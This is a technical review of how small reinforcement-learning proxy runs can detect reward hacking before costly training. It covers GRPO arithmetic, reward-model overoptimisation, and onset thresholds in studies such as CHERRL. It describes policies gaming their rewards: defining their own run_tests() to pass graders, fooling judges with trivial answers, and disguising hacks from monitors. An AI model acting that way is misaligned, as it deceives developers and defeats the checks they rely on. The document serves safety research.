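# Small Reinforcement Learning Runs as Early Detectors of Reward Hacking

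## What a proxy run is and how it is set up

A proxy run is a small reinforcement learning run that developers use to predict how a larger planned run, called the full run, will behave. One use is catching reward hacking early. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. If this happens in the proxy run, it may also happen in the full run, and the developers can fix the scoring before paying for the full run.

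*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites an August 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. Closing every loophole in advance also gets harder as training environments become more like real software work.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training, when the model can already follow instructions. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. At each training step, the training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the policy writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. A reward source scores every rollout. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, making rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely and rollouts like the low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy writes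 new rollouts in the next step.

Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning on language models differs from older reinforcement learning in games and control problems because the whole answer usually counts as one action, gets one score, and has no influence on which prompt comes next. The single score matters for hacking because, if a forty-line program contains one dishonest line, the optimiser reinforces all forty lines together.

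Many runs also hold the policy near its starting point. They subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from where it began. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started as, and $\beta$ the strength of the pull back. A small $\beta$ leaves the policy free to travel a long way for reward, including reward it ought not to get.

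### Training reward and gold check

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of reward source. The first is a learned reward model, a network that predicts, as a single number, how much people would prefer an answer. It tends to overrate an authoritative tone and tidy formatting because those won approval in its training data. The second is a language model acting as judge, whose blind spots the policy can exploit. The third is a program, such as a suite of unit tests or a maths checker. Programs give the clearest verdicts, but they score only what they can check, typically the final output.

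None of these quite measures what the developers want. Wang and colleagues write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true worth of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the training reward, which is the score used in training. Nobody can compute $r^*$ directly, so experimenters substitute a gold check, a more trustworthy measure of success that they keep out of training.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, for example, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a language-model judge as its only reward. Their gold check was a rule-based program that compared the model's final boxed answer with the reference answer. It agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers without a box. Both measures were applied to the same rollouts, so hacking shows up as answers that the judge accepts and the gold check rejects.

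A developer with a quick, reliable gold check would train on it. Outside experiments, the trustworthy measure is often slow, such as an expert reading the output. One advantage of a small run is that it produces few enough rollouts to make such a measure practical.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in strictness. In Skalse and colleagues' formal account, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, the term applies only when optimising the imperfect reward lowers the expected true reward. Experimenters need a definition they can apply to individual rollouts, so they count a rollout as a hack if it gains training reward through a flaw in the reward source (a loophole) without doing the task. Under this looser definition, a policy can get better at the real task and still hack in some rollouts.

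Wang and colleagues trace the problem to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score and real quality mostly go together. Hard optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where scores and quality diverge.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the experiments on proxy runs use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how good a score to expect on each prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. It takes the rollout's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

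$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result is the rollout's advantage, which is the same for every token in the rollout. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a larger one raises its likelihood more.

Take a group of 8 rollouts in which each reward is 0 or 1, and let $q$ be the share that the reward source accepts. The mean is $q$ and the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, so an accepted rollout gets the advantage that Lyu and colleagues use in their analysis:

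$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the reward source accepts only one of the eight rollouts on a hard problem, then $q = 1/8$, the success gets an advantage of about 2.47, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.35. On an easier problem with six successes, each success gets about 0.54 and each of the two failures about −1.62. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

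This calculation does not depend on why the reward source accepted a rollout, so a lone hack on a hard prompt gets the same 2.47 as a lone honest solution would. Honest solutions are scarce on hard prompts, so a hack there will often be the only success in its group. The update toward it is then more than four times as strong as the update toward one of six successes.

### What gets smaller and what has to stay the same

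The most obvious way to make a run smaller is to shrink the policy. Deng and colleagues fitted a forecasting tool on runs of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, and used it to predict runs of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. One run of the larger model took about 49 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, while ten runs of the smaller one took about 133 in total. The smaller model has about a seventh of the parameters but took roughly a quarter of the GPU-hours per run. Ten small runs used nearly as much compute as three large ones, so they are worth doing when developers have many candidate versions of the full run to compare, but hardly worth doing when they have only one.

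A developer can also train on a subset of the prompts or cut the number of steps, though a shorter run may stop before the hacking starts. The most drastic option is to skip training and use best-of-n sampling, in which the unchanged policy writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one that the reward source scores highest. A larger n stands in for more training.

The proxy run must use the same reward source as the full run, down to details that look trivial. Lyu and colleagues gave each judge the same prompt template and answer string in their tests as in training. One of their judges, which other researchers had fine-tuned, accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, while its base model did so on 13%. A developer who swaps the planned judge for a cheaper related model is therefore testing a different set of loopholes. The proxy run must also give the policy the same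 access as the full run, including any ability to edit files or write its own tests.

Other settings affect when hacking occurs and may not need to match exactly, as long as the difference is taken into account. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, hacking took over earlier with more rollouts per prompt, and ordering prompts from easy to hard also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. The KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ varies widely between papers. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in most of Deng and colleagues' runs, while Lyu and colleagues used no penalty.

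Prompt difficulty cannot stay fixed when the policy shrinks, because a smaller model solves fewer of the same problems. This lowers $q$ and gives a lone hack a larger advantage, which by itself should make a small run hack more readily than the full run. But a weaker model may be unable to write the hack at all, and the formula does not determine which effect is larger.

Unlike a proxy run, a static test of the reward source involves no policy. The tester gives the source a list of known bad answers and counts how many it accepts. Lyu and colleagues recount a case from Huang and colleagues in which a judge that failed such tests at high rates was not exploited during reinforcement learning, while a more accurate judge fine-tuned from the same model was. The static test measured which bad answers the judges accept, but not how often the policy writes them. A proxy run measures both together.

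Developers can monitor the full run with the same instruments they use on a proxy run, but by the time they detect hacking, they have already spent the money. Deng and colleagues allow their forecasts to use smaller reference runs and rollouts from the full run's starting policy, but no updates or intermediate checkpoints from the full run. They also cite evidence that models learn to disguise their hacking when developers build a monitor's verdict into the reward. A proxy run does not put pressure to disguise hacking on the model the developers intend to keep.

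### A run in detail: the model that writes its own tests

One environment that recurs in this literature consists of 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice website. Each prompt states a problem and adds that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but doesn't show that function. The environment is flawed because the policy can define its own `run_tests()`, which the grading code will then run. A function that prints a few values and raises no error is enough to pass.

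Deng and colleagues give the training reward as

$$r = 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{passes the true tests or the loophole check}]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. An honest solution earns 3.5 and so does a successful hack. An honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. In a group of 16 with fifteen such failures and a single hack, the GRPO arithmetic gives the hack an advantage of 3.75.

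The standard run trains Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps, each with a batch of 256 rollouts (16 prompts with 16 rollouts each). This comes to about 51,000 rollouts, or a little more than three passes through the problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacks or attempts to hack in 0.09% of its answers, which at this batch size is one attempt every four or five steps. That was enough for the model to learn to hack in the environment's original runs. Hacked rollouts outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps, and after training the model hacked on 79% of its attempts at held-out problems. Hacking stayed near zero in control runs with the loophole closed, so the odd sentence in the prompt does not produce the behaviour without the reward.

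Labelling takes more care than one might expect. Deng and colleagues put every rollout into one of three classes:

- **Hack.** The code fails the true tests but passes the policy's own `run_tests()`, or else that function is harmful, whether or not the solution works. "Harmful" means that the function passes a placeholder that just returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the true tests.
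- **Correct.** The code passes all the true tests, and `run_tests()` is absent or harmless.
- **Other.** Everything else, such as wrong answers, timeouts and code that does not parse.

How to count working solutions that also include a rigged test function is a judgement call, and it affects the results. In the original runs, a further 14% of answers after training solved the problem but also defined the function, and the 79% figure excludes them.

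At every step, Deng and colleagues log each rollout's text, label and reward. Before training, they also sample the starting policy 1,024 times on each problem to estimate per-prompt hacking and success rates. This produces about a million rollouts, about twenty times as many as a 200-step run, but requires no weight updates. A standard run takes about three hours on four Nvidia H200 chips.

Whether a run counts as a proxy depends on what it stands in for. Deng and colleagues use a 0.6-billion-parameter run as the proxy for a 4-billion-parameter run, but both are tiny next to a commercial laboratory's training runs. The researchers also knew the loophole in advance and wrote a detector for it. A developer looking for unknown flaws has no such detector and must rely on the gap between the training reward and the gold check, and on reading the rollouts.

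A small run that shows no hacking is hard to interpret, even when the judge has a known flaw. Lyu and colleagues ran three control runs of 300 steps against the most easily fooled judge in their main set, and no hacking took hold. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 sampled responses matched any of fourteen patterns known to fool a judge. When they first fine-tuned the policy on data in which such answers replaced about a quarter of the examples, hacking took hold in all three matching runs, although the judge was equally flawed. A warning from a small run can also mislead, because a stronger policy that solves the problems honestly may never come to rely on the trick. It is still unclear how well the result of a small run predicts what will happen in the full run.

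## Why a reward model has to be optimised against to be tested

The practice of watching a small run for the point where reward and quality diverge goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They wanted to know how hard developers can optimise a policy against a learned reward model before the policy's answers get worse. Asking people to rate the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had the gold model label pairs of answers and used about 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check the quality of the policy's answers.

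Gao and colleagues gave a policy with 1.2 billion parameters the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used best-of-n sampling, with a 12-million-parameter reward model scoring the answers. The top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", and out of 100 it was a sentence describing a tornado. The small reward model gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Results on a single question are erratic. Out of 30,000 answers, the top-scoring one was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Averaged over many prompts, though, the gold score rises and then falls as the number of answers grows, while the small model's score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

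### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling the curve that fitted was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning (they used PPO) it was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between reward models and between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves and $b$ sets how fast the reward model's flaws reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$.

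The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 well. Over that range, the KL divergence, which is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for best-of-n, rises from about 5.9 to about 10. They picked the reinforcement learning formula by trying several on curves they already had, so fitting it to the early part of a curve and checking it on the later part was a weaker test.

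In reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fit every reward-model size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the constants changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much fresh data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not.

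This is another reason to give a proxy run the same reward model as the full run. A smaller reward model has a larger $b$, so the gold score peaks sooner, and a small run that uses one will show a decline that the full run might reach much later or never.

### How far a short run can forecast the peak

If the formula holds, a developer could in principle run a few hundred steps, measure gold scores, fit $a$ and $b$, and calculate where quality will peak. Gao and colleagues plot their constants without tabulating them, so the numbers here are invented. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak lies at $d = \exp(1.5) \approx 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20. Lowering $b$ by an eighth, to 0.35, moves the peak to $d \approx 6.41$ and roughly doubles the KL divergence there, to about 41.

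| KL divergence | Gold gain if b = 0.4 | Gold gain if b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 9 | 1.68 | 1.85 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |

At a KL divergence of 1 the logarithm is zero, so $b$ drops out, the two curves cross, and measurements there give no information about $b$. At a KL divergence of 4 the curves are still only 0.07 apart. Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to a variance of 1, and on that scale the average of 100 expert-rated answers has a standard error of about 0.1. A developer relying on these ratings could not tell the curves apart at this stage, even knowing $a$ exactly. The formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues think it probably fails near there, where a short run gets much of its data.

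The peak KL is sensitive to $b$ because it depends on $a/b$ exponentially. It equals $\exp(2a/b - 2)$, so at $a/b = 2.5$ an error of 1% in $b$ moves it by about 5%. In the best-of-n formula, the same drop of an eighth in $b$ would move the peak KL by only 31%. The error also looks smaller when measured in training steps. Without a KL penalty, KL in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the policy in the example reached a KL of 4 at step 100, it would peak at about step 224 or about step 320, which is still a wide gap for someone deciding when to stop an expensive run. The height of the peak is easier to forecast than its position, since the two heights in the example, 1.79 and 2.24, differ by only a quarter.

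In this setup, a KL penalty slowed the policy's drift, but the gold score at any given KL was about the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

A more recent experiment with the same design is *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models from base models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law has a different shape. Performance scales roughly as

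$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and $K$ is the KL budget. Up to the point where $K$ matches $\log M$, quality grows with $\sqrt{K}$, the same $d$ as before. Past it, more optimisation brings nothing. The law holds only up to constant factors, so it gives no KL value at which to stop, but it does imply that moving the ceiling is expensive: doubling the useful budget means squaring the number of comparisons. The fit is very good ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). The optimisation procedures it names are best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the starting policy's answers towards those with high reward. It therefore bears more on the best-of-n curve of 2022 than on the reinforcement learning one, which is the one a proxy run needs.

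In both experiments, the gold model is itself a reward model, so any error it shares with the smaller ones goes undetected, as does any gap between its labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model. They advise caution in extrapolating the curves to models strong enough to use them.

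### What an accuracy test misses

All of this is a lot of work, and a static test of accuracy takes much less. The tester collects pairs of answers in which one is clearly better and counts how often the reward model scores the better one higher.

Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose that the training reward equals the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in true quality is then the gain in training reward multiplied by

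$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in reward is a real gain in quality. Such a reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, so a tester who measured 75% accuracy could work out that share without training anything. True quality would also never fall, however hard the developers optimised.

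But the gold scores do fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers that continue long after extra length stops helping. It takes optimisation to produce such answers, so a test set of ordinary answers contains few of them. This is the basic reason to test a reward model by optimising against it.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They measured the outcome by comparing the gold-score gain from optimising against the imperfect reward model with the gain from optimising against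 the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome (1 would mean the same order) was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Choosing the most accurate reward model for PPO did about as well, by their ranking measure, as always getting the second-best policy.

Accuracy was less informative about overoptimisation itself. As best-of-n selection got stricter, the gold score barely dropped with one reward model as gold, but with another it dropped for nearly every reward model optimised against. Yet these cases included pairs of reward models with similar accuracy.

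Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sound more optimistic in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different well-known reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. After 12,190 votes, their best predictor of the copies' ratings was the reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs, with a 77% correlation. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the ratings. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated copy, which scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error.

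The two papers differ more in their wording than in their numbers. Wen and colleagues call their correlation weak, but on the measure that Frick and colleagues use, it was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. A correlation of 0.77 from nine data points is also very uncertain. Its standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for this metric being the best of many.

For reward hacking, the more important difference is that Frick and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The reward models chose those answers from samples of the starting policy, so they never scored answers from a policy that training had changed. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may suffer more from overoptimisation. Their 77% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether an accurate reward model would withstand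 a reinforcement learning run.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark in which the reward model must usually pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Benchmark scores roughly identified the worst reward models, but training with those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 always produced about the same task average, near the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model.

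Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, which limits what we can infer about hacking from this plateau. If the curve rises and then falls, that checkpoint is near the peak, and the result leaves out the fall. Two reward models could get the same score even if one collapsed soon afterwards and the other held up for thousands of steps.

They also found an exception to the plateau. When the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or its training prompts differed from those used in PPO, results dropped sharply, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. They advise using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to train a new one for one's own policy, instead of using the published model as it is.

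In both papers that tried the two methods, reward model accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. This would be expected if reward models fail mainly on unusual answers, since best-of-n only picks among answers that the starting policy already gives, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy. This difference also limits best-of-n as a low-compute substitute for a proxy run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL in a best-of-n test doesn't carry over to a training run. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against training reward, which is a better way to compare them.

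### Why the answer depends on the policy

Accuracy has another limitation, which applies even to ordinary answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy measures only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are. Reinforcement learning depends on those distances. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even when the order is perfect.

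Their measure is reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the average variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of a gold reward model without changing their order. The resulting model had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. It trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to including the compressed model, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy does not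 always correlate negatively with the gain. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These runs used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline from each reward but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division makes small reward differences larger again, which should weaken the effect.

High variance makes training fast, whether the policy gets better or worse. In longer runs, the gold score levelled off sooner when training used the learned reward models than when it used the gold model, and it could start to fall. In a separate experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance for every starting policy also produced the largest rise in training reward, but it was inaccurate and the extra reward did not bring a higher gold score. An accuracy test would have flagged this model. However, the best reward model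 also depended on the starting policy, and no test that leaves out the policy can account for that.

This is a reason to run a policy at all, but the small policy in a proxy run may get a different reward variance from the same reward model than the full-size policy would. If the small policy's answers all score about the same, the policy will hardly change, and the run will look free of reward hacking only because so little training has happened.

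Evidence from 2022 suggested that policy size has little effect on overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimised against the same reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between training reward and gold score. The larger policy also drifted slightly less per step. If this held generally, a developer could find the peak with a small policy and expect it at the same KL in the full run. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and say they may have missed a trend.

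Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, got a less convenient result, in which training stability did not rise or fall steadily with model size. They trained Pythia models, an open family built for comparing sizes, to summarise Reddit posts. Instead of the usual KL penalty, they gave the policy a bonus for keeping its outputs varied (maximum entropy reinforcement learning). The 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models drifted steadily from their starting points without an immediate collapse. The 2.8-billion model had already overoptimised severely at similar KL values. It did this at both of the low learning rates they tried and never beat its starting point, while the other two sizes trained stably at the higher rate.

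Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration once, on one task, so their results don't establish a general rule about model size. They say that they cannot fully separate the odd pattern from ordinary variation between runs. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did fail with every bonus strength they tested, which makes a single unlucky run an unlikely explanation. The missing KL penalty probably matters more than model size, because with the penalty in place the same model trained stably at a learning rate ten times higher. Still, a developer who tested settings on the 1-billion model would have approved ones that made the 2.8-billion model fail, and one who tested on the 2.8-billion model would have rejected settings that worked at 6.9 billion.

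## Onset: fixing the step at which hacking begins

A proxy run gives an early warning only if its signal comes before hacking begins, and researchers define that starting point differently. One candidate is the step where the gold score peaks, but that score is an average, so it can keep rising while a growing minority of rollouts are hacks. In recent experiments, researchers track the hacks directly and define onset as the first step at which some measure of them crosses a threshold.

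### Two thresholds on one curve

Deng and colleagues put onset at the first training step where at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Lyu and colleagues use a much lower threshold and a separate evaluation. Every 10 steps, their policy answers 100 problems twice, and they record the share of these 200 answers that follow a given hacking pattern, fail the gold check and still get the judge's approval. The pattern's onset is the first evaluation where this share is at least 5 percentage points above its value at step 0, provided the next evaluation also meets that threshold. Measuring from step 0 keeps the judge's initial errors from counting as hacking, and requiring two evaluations in a row filters out some noise.

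Suppose a run has a single loophole and the hack rate doubles every 10 steps (the numbers are invented):

| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% |

The half-of-rollouts rule puts onset at step 60. The 5-point rule puts it at step 30, because the hacking rate reaches the required 6% then and is still above it at step 40. A warning at step 40 would therefore come 20 steps before onset under the first rule and 10 steps after it under the second.

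The size of this disagreement depends on how fast hacking grows. Going from 6% to 50% takes about three doublings, which is 30 steps here but would be 150 if the rate doubled every 50 steps. Changing the 5-point threshold has a similar but smaller effect. In the example, a 2.5-point threshold would put onset at step 20, and a 10-point threshold would put it at step 40. Lyu and colleagues tried thresholds in this range on their 24 core runs, requiring either one or two evaluations above the threshold, and the number of onsets varied only between 9 and 12. Under the looser rules, a few brief rises also counted as onsets, some of only 5 answers in 200.

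The 5-point rule also applies to each hacking pattern separately, while the half-of-rollouts rule pools all hacks. If two loopholes each accounted for half of the hacks in the example, neither would show a 5-point rise until step 40.

A high threshold can fail because hacking may level off before reaching it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained a coding model against an incomplete test suite, and the hack rate levelled off near 65%. A threshold of half of all rollouts is more than three quarters of that ceiling, and hacking would never have reached it if the rate had levelled off at 45%. The onset step also depends on which solutions count as hacks. The paper counts a solution as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the training tests and below 0.1 on the complete tests. It counts a solution as narrowly honest if it passes the training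 tests but scores between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete ones. Narrowly honest solutions became more common before open hacking became dominant, so counting them as hacks would move onset earlier under any threshold.

Setting onset at the step where half of the rollouts are hacks is reasonable for measuring how long a run stays useful. It is too generous for judging a warning signal, because a signal that first fires when a third of the rollouts are already hacks would still count as early.

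### CHERRL: planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

Both rules need someone to recognise a hack. This is harder with open-ended tasks, such as medical advice, where a language-model judge scores answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria) and no program can check the result. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting the flaw themselves. (They are a different team from the one that wrote the survey of reward hacking.) Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the training reward as

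$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main runs. "Clean" only means that the score contains no planted bonus. The ordinary judge may have biases of its own, although its scores differed from those of two of the researchers by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

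Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions. Each run had one planted bias, which rewarded particular words, a warm tone (such as a reassuring closing), self-praise, or a fixed format. The four biases and two datasets made eight settings. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B.

Their definition of onset requires two signals at the same step. The reward gap is the amount by which the average training reward in a step exceeds the average clean score:

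$$G(t) = \overline{J}_{\text{biased}}(t) - \overline{J}_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

The bars mark averages over all the rollouts of step $t$. Shortcut prevalence is the percentage of high-scoring rollouts that contain the planted feature:

$$M(t) = 100\cdot\frac{1}{|H_t|}\sum_{i\in H_t}\mathbf{1}[c(i)=1]$$

Here $H_t$ is the set of rollouts with a training reward of at least 0.99, and $c(i)$ is 1 if a fixed text-matching rule finds the feature in rollout $i$. Wang and colleagues leave $M(t)$ undefined when fewer than 20 rollouts score this high. They average each signal over a five-step window centred on $t$ and look for the first step where both averages meet their thresholds.

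Each pairing of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) gives a candidate onset, 12 in all, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of thresholds. The most frequent candidate becomes the reference onset, with ties going to the earliest step, and the earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it. In five of the six hacked runs, the reference onset is also the earliest candidate, so the reference onsets tend toward the early end of their intervals.

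Substituting the reward formula into the gap $G(t)$ cancels the clean score and leaves $\alpha$ times the share of rollouts that get the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the three gap thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of rollouts getting it. Both signals therefore count appearances of the planted feature, one using a language model and the other using text matching. The onset rule does not require quality to fall, although in the hacked runs the clean score did fall or level off while the training reward kept climbing.

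Prevalence will also usually be higher among high-scoring rollouts than overall, because a rollout with the 0.5 bonus can reach 0.99 on a clean score of 0.49, while a rollout without it needs a nearly perfect clean score.

Six of the eight settings were hacked:

| Dataset | Planted bias | Reference onset | Interval | Odds ratio, steps 1–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
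| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy never adopted the warm tone on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features are so rare on those tasks that the policy would have needed much longer to find them.

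The intervals from real runs show the same effect as the invented curve. In the HealthBench run with planted words, prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, and all 12 threshold pairs give onsets within 4 steps of each other. In the VerInstruct format run, prevalence took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and the candidate onsets are up to 142 steps apart. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow growth to how difficult the format is to produce. When they explicitly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three features.

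Earlier onset did not mean more damage. The HealthBench model trained with the tone bias had the earliest onset, yet it finished with a benchmark score of 43.2, slightly above its 42.8 before training. The model trained with the self-praise bias began hacking almost 400 steps later and finished at 36.1. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

Five of the researchers also labelled 120 responses from four of the runs as showing no shortcut, an emerging one or a dominant one, without knowing which step each response came from. All five agreed on 71% of the responses, which supports the idea that people can see these shortcuts reliably. But the reported statistics don't validate the onset steps, because they measure only agreement among the labellers and not whether the labels change near the reference onset.

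### Predicting onset from the first 60 steps

The last column of the table contains an early predictor. Wang and colleagues asked whether the planted feature appeared more often in successful answers or in failed ones during the first 60 steps, before any of the runs had begun hacking. An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If $p_s$ is the share of successful answers that contain the feature and $p_f$ the share of failed ones that do, the odds ratio is

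$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_s/(1-p_s)}{p_f/(1-p_f)}$$

For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of failed answers contain self-praise, the odds are about 0.11 and 0.20 and the ratio is 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

In both datasets, a lower ratio went with a later onset. Wang and colleagues propose that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it tends to accompany. This is plausible because GRPO compares answers within each group. With a bonus of 0.5, a poor answer with a clean score of 0.2 gets 0.7, which is still below a good answer that gets 0.9 without the bonus. If the feature appears mostly in poor answers, training does less to make it more common.

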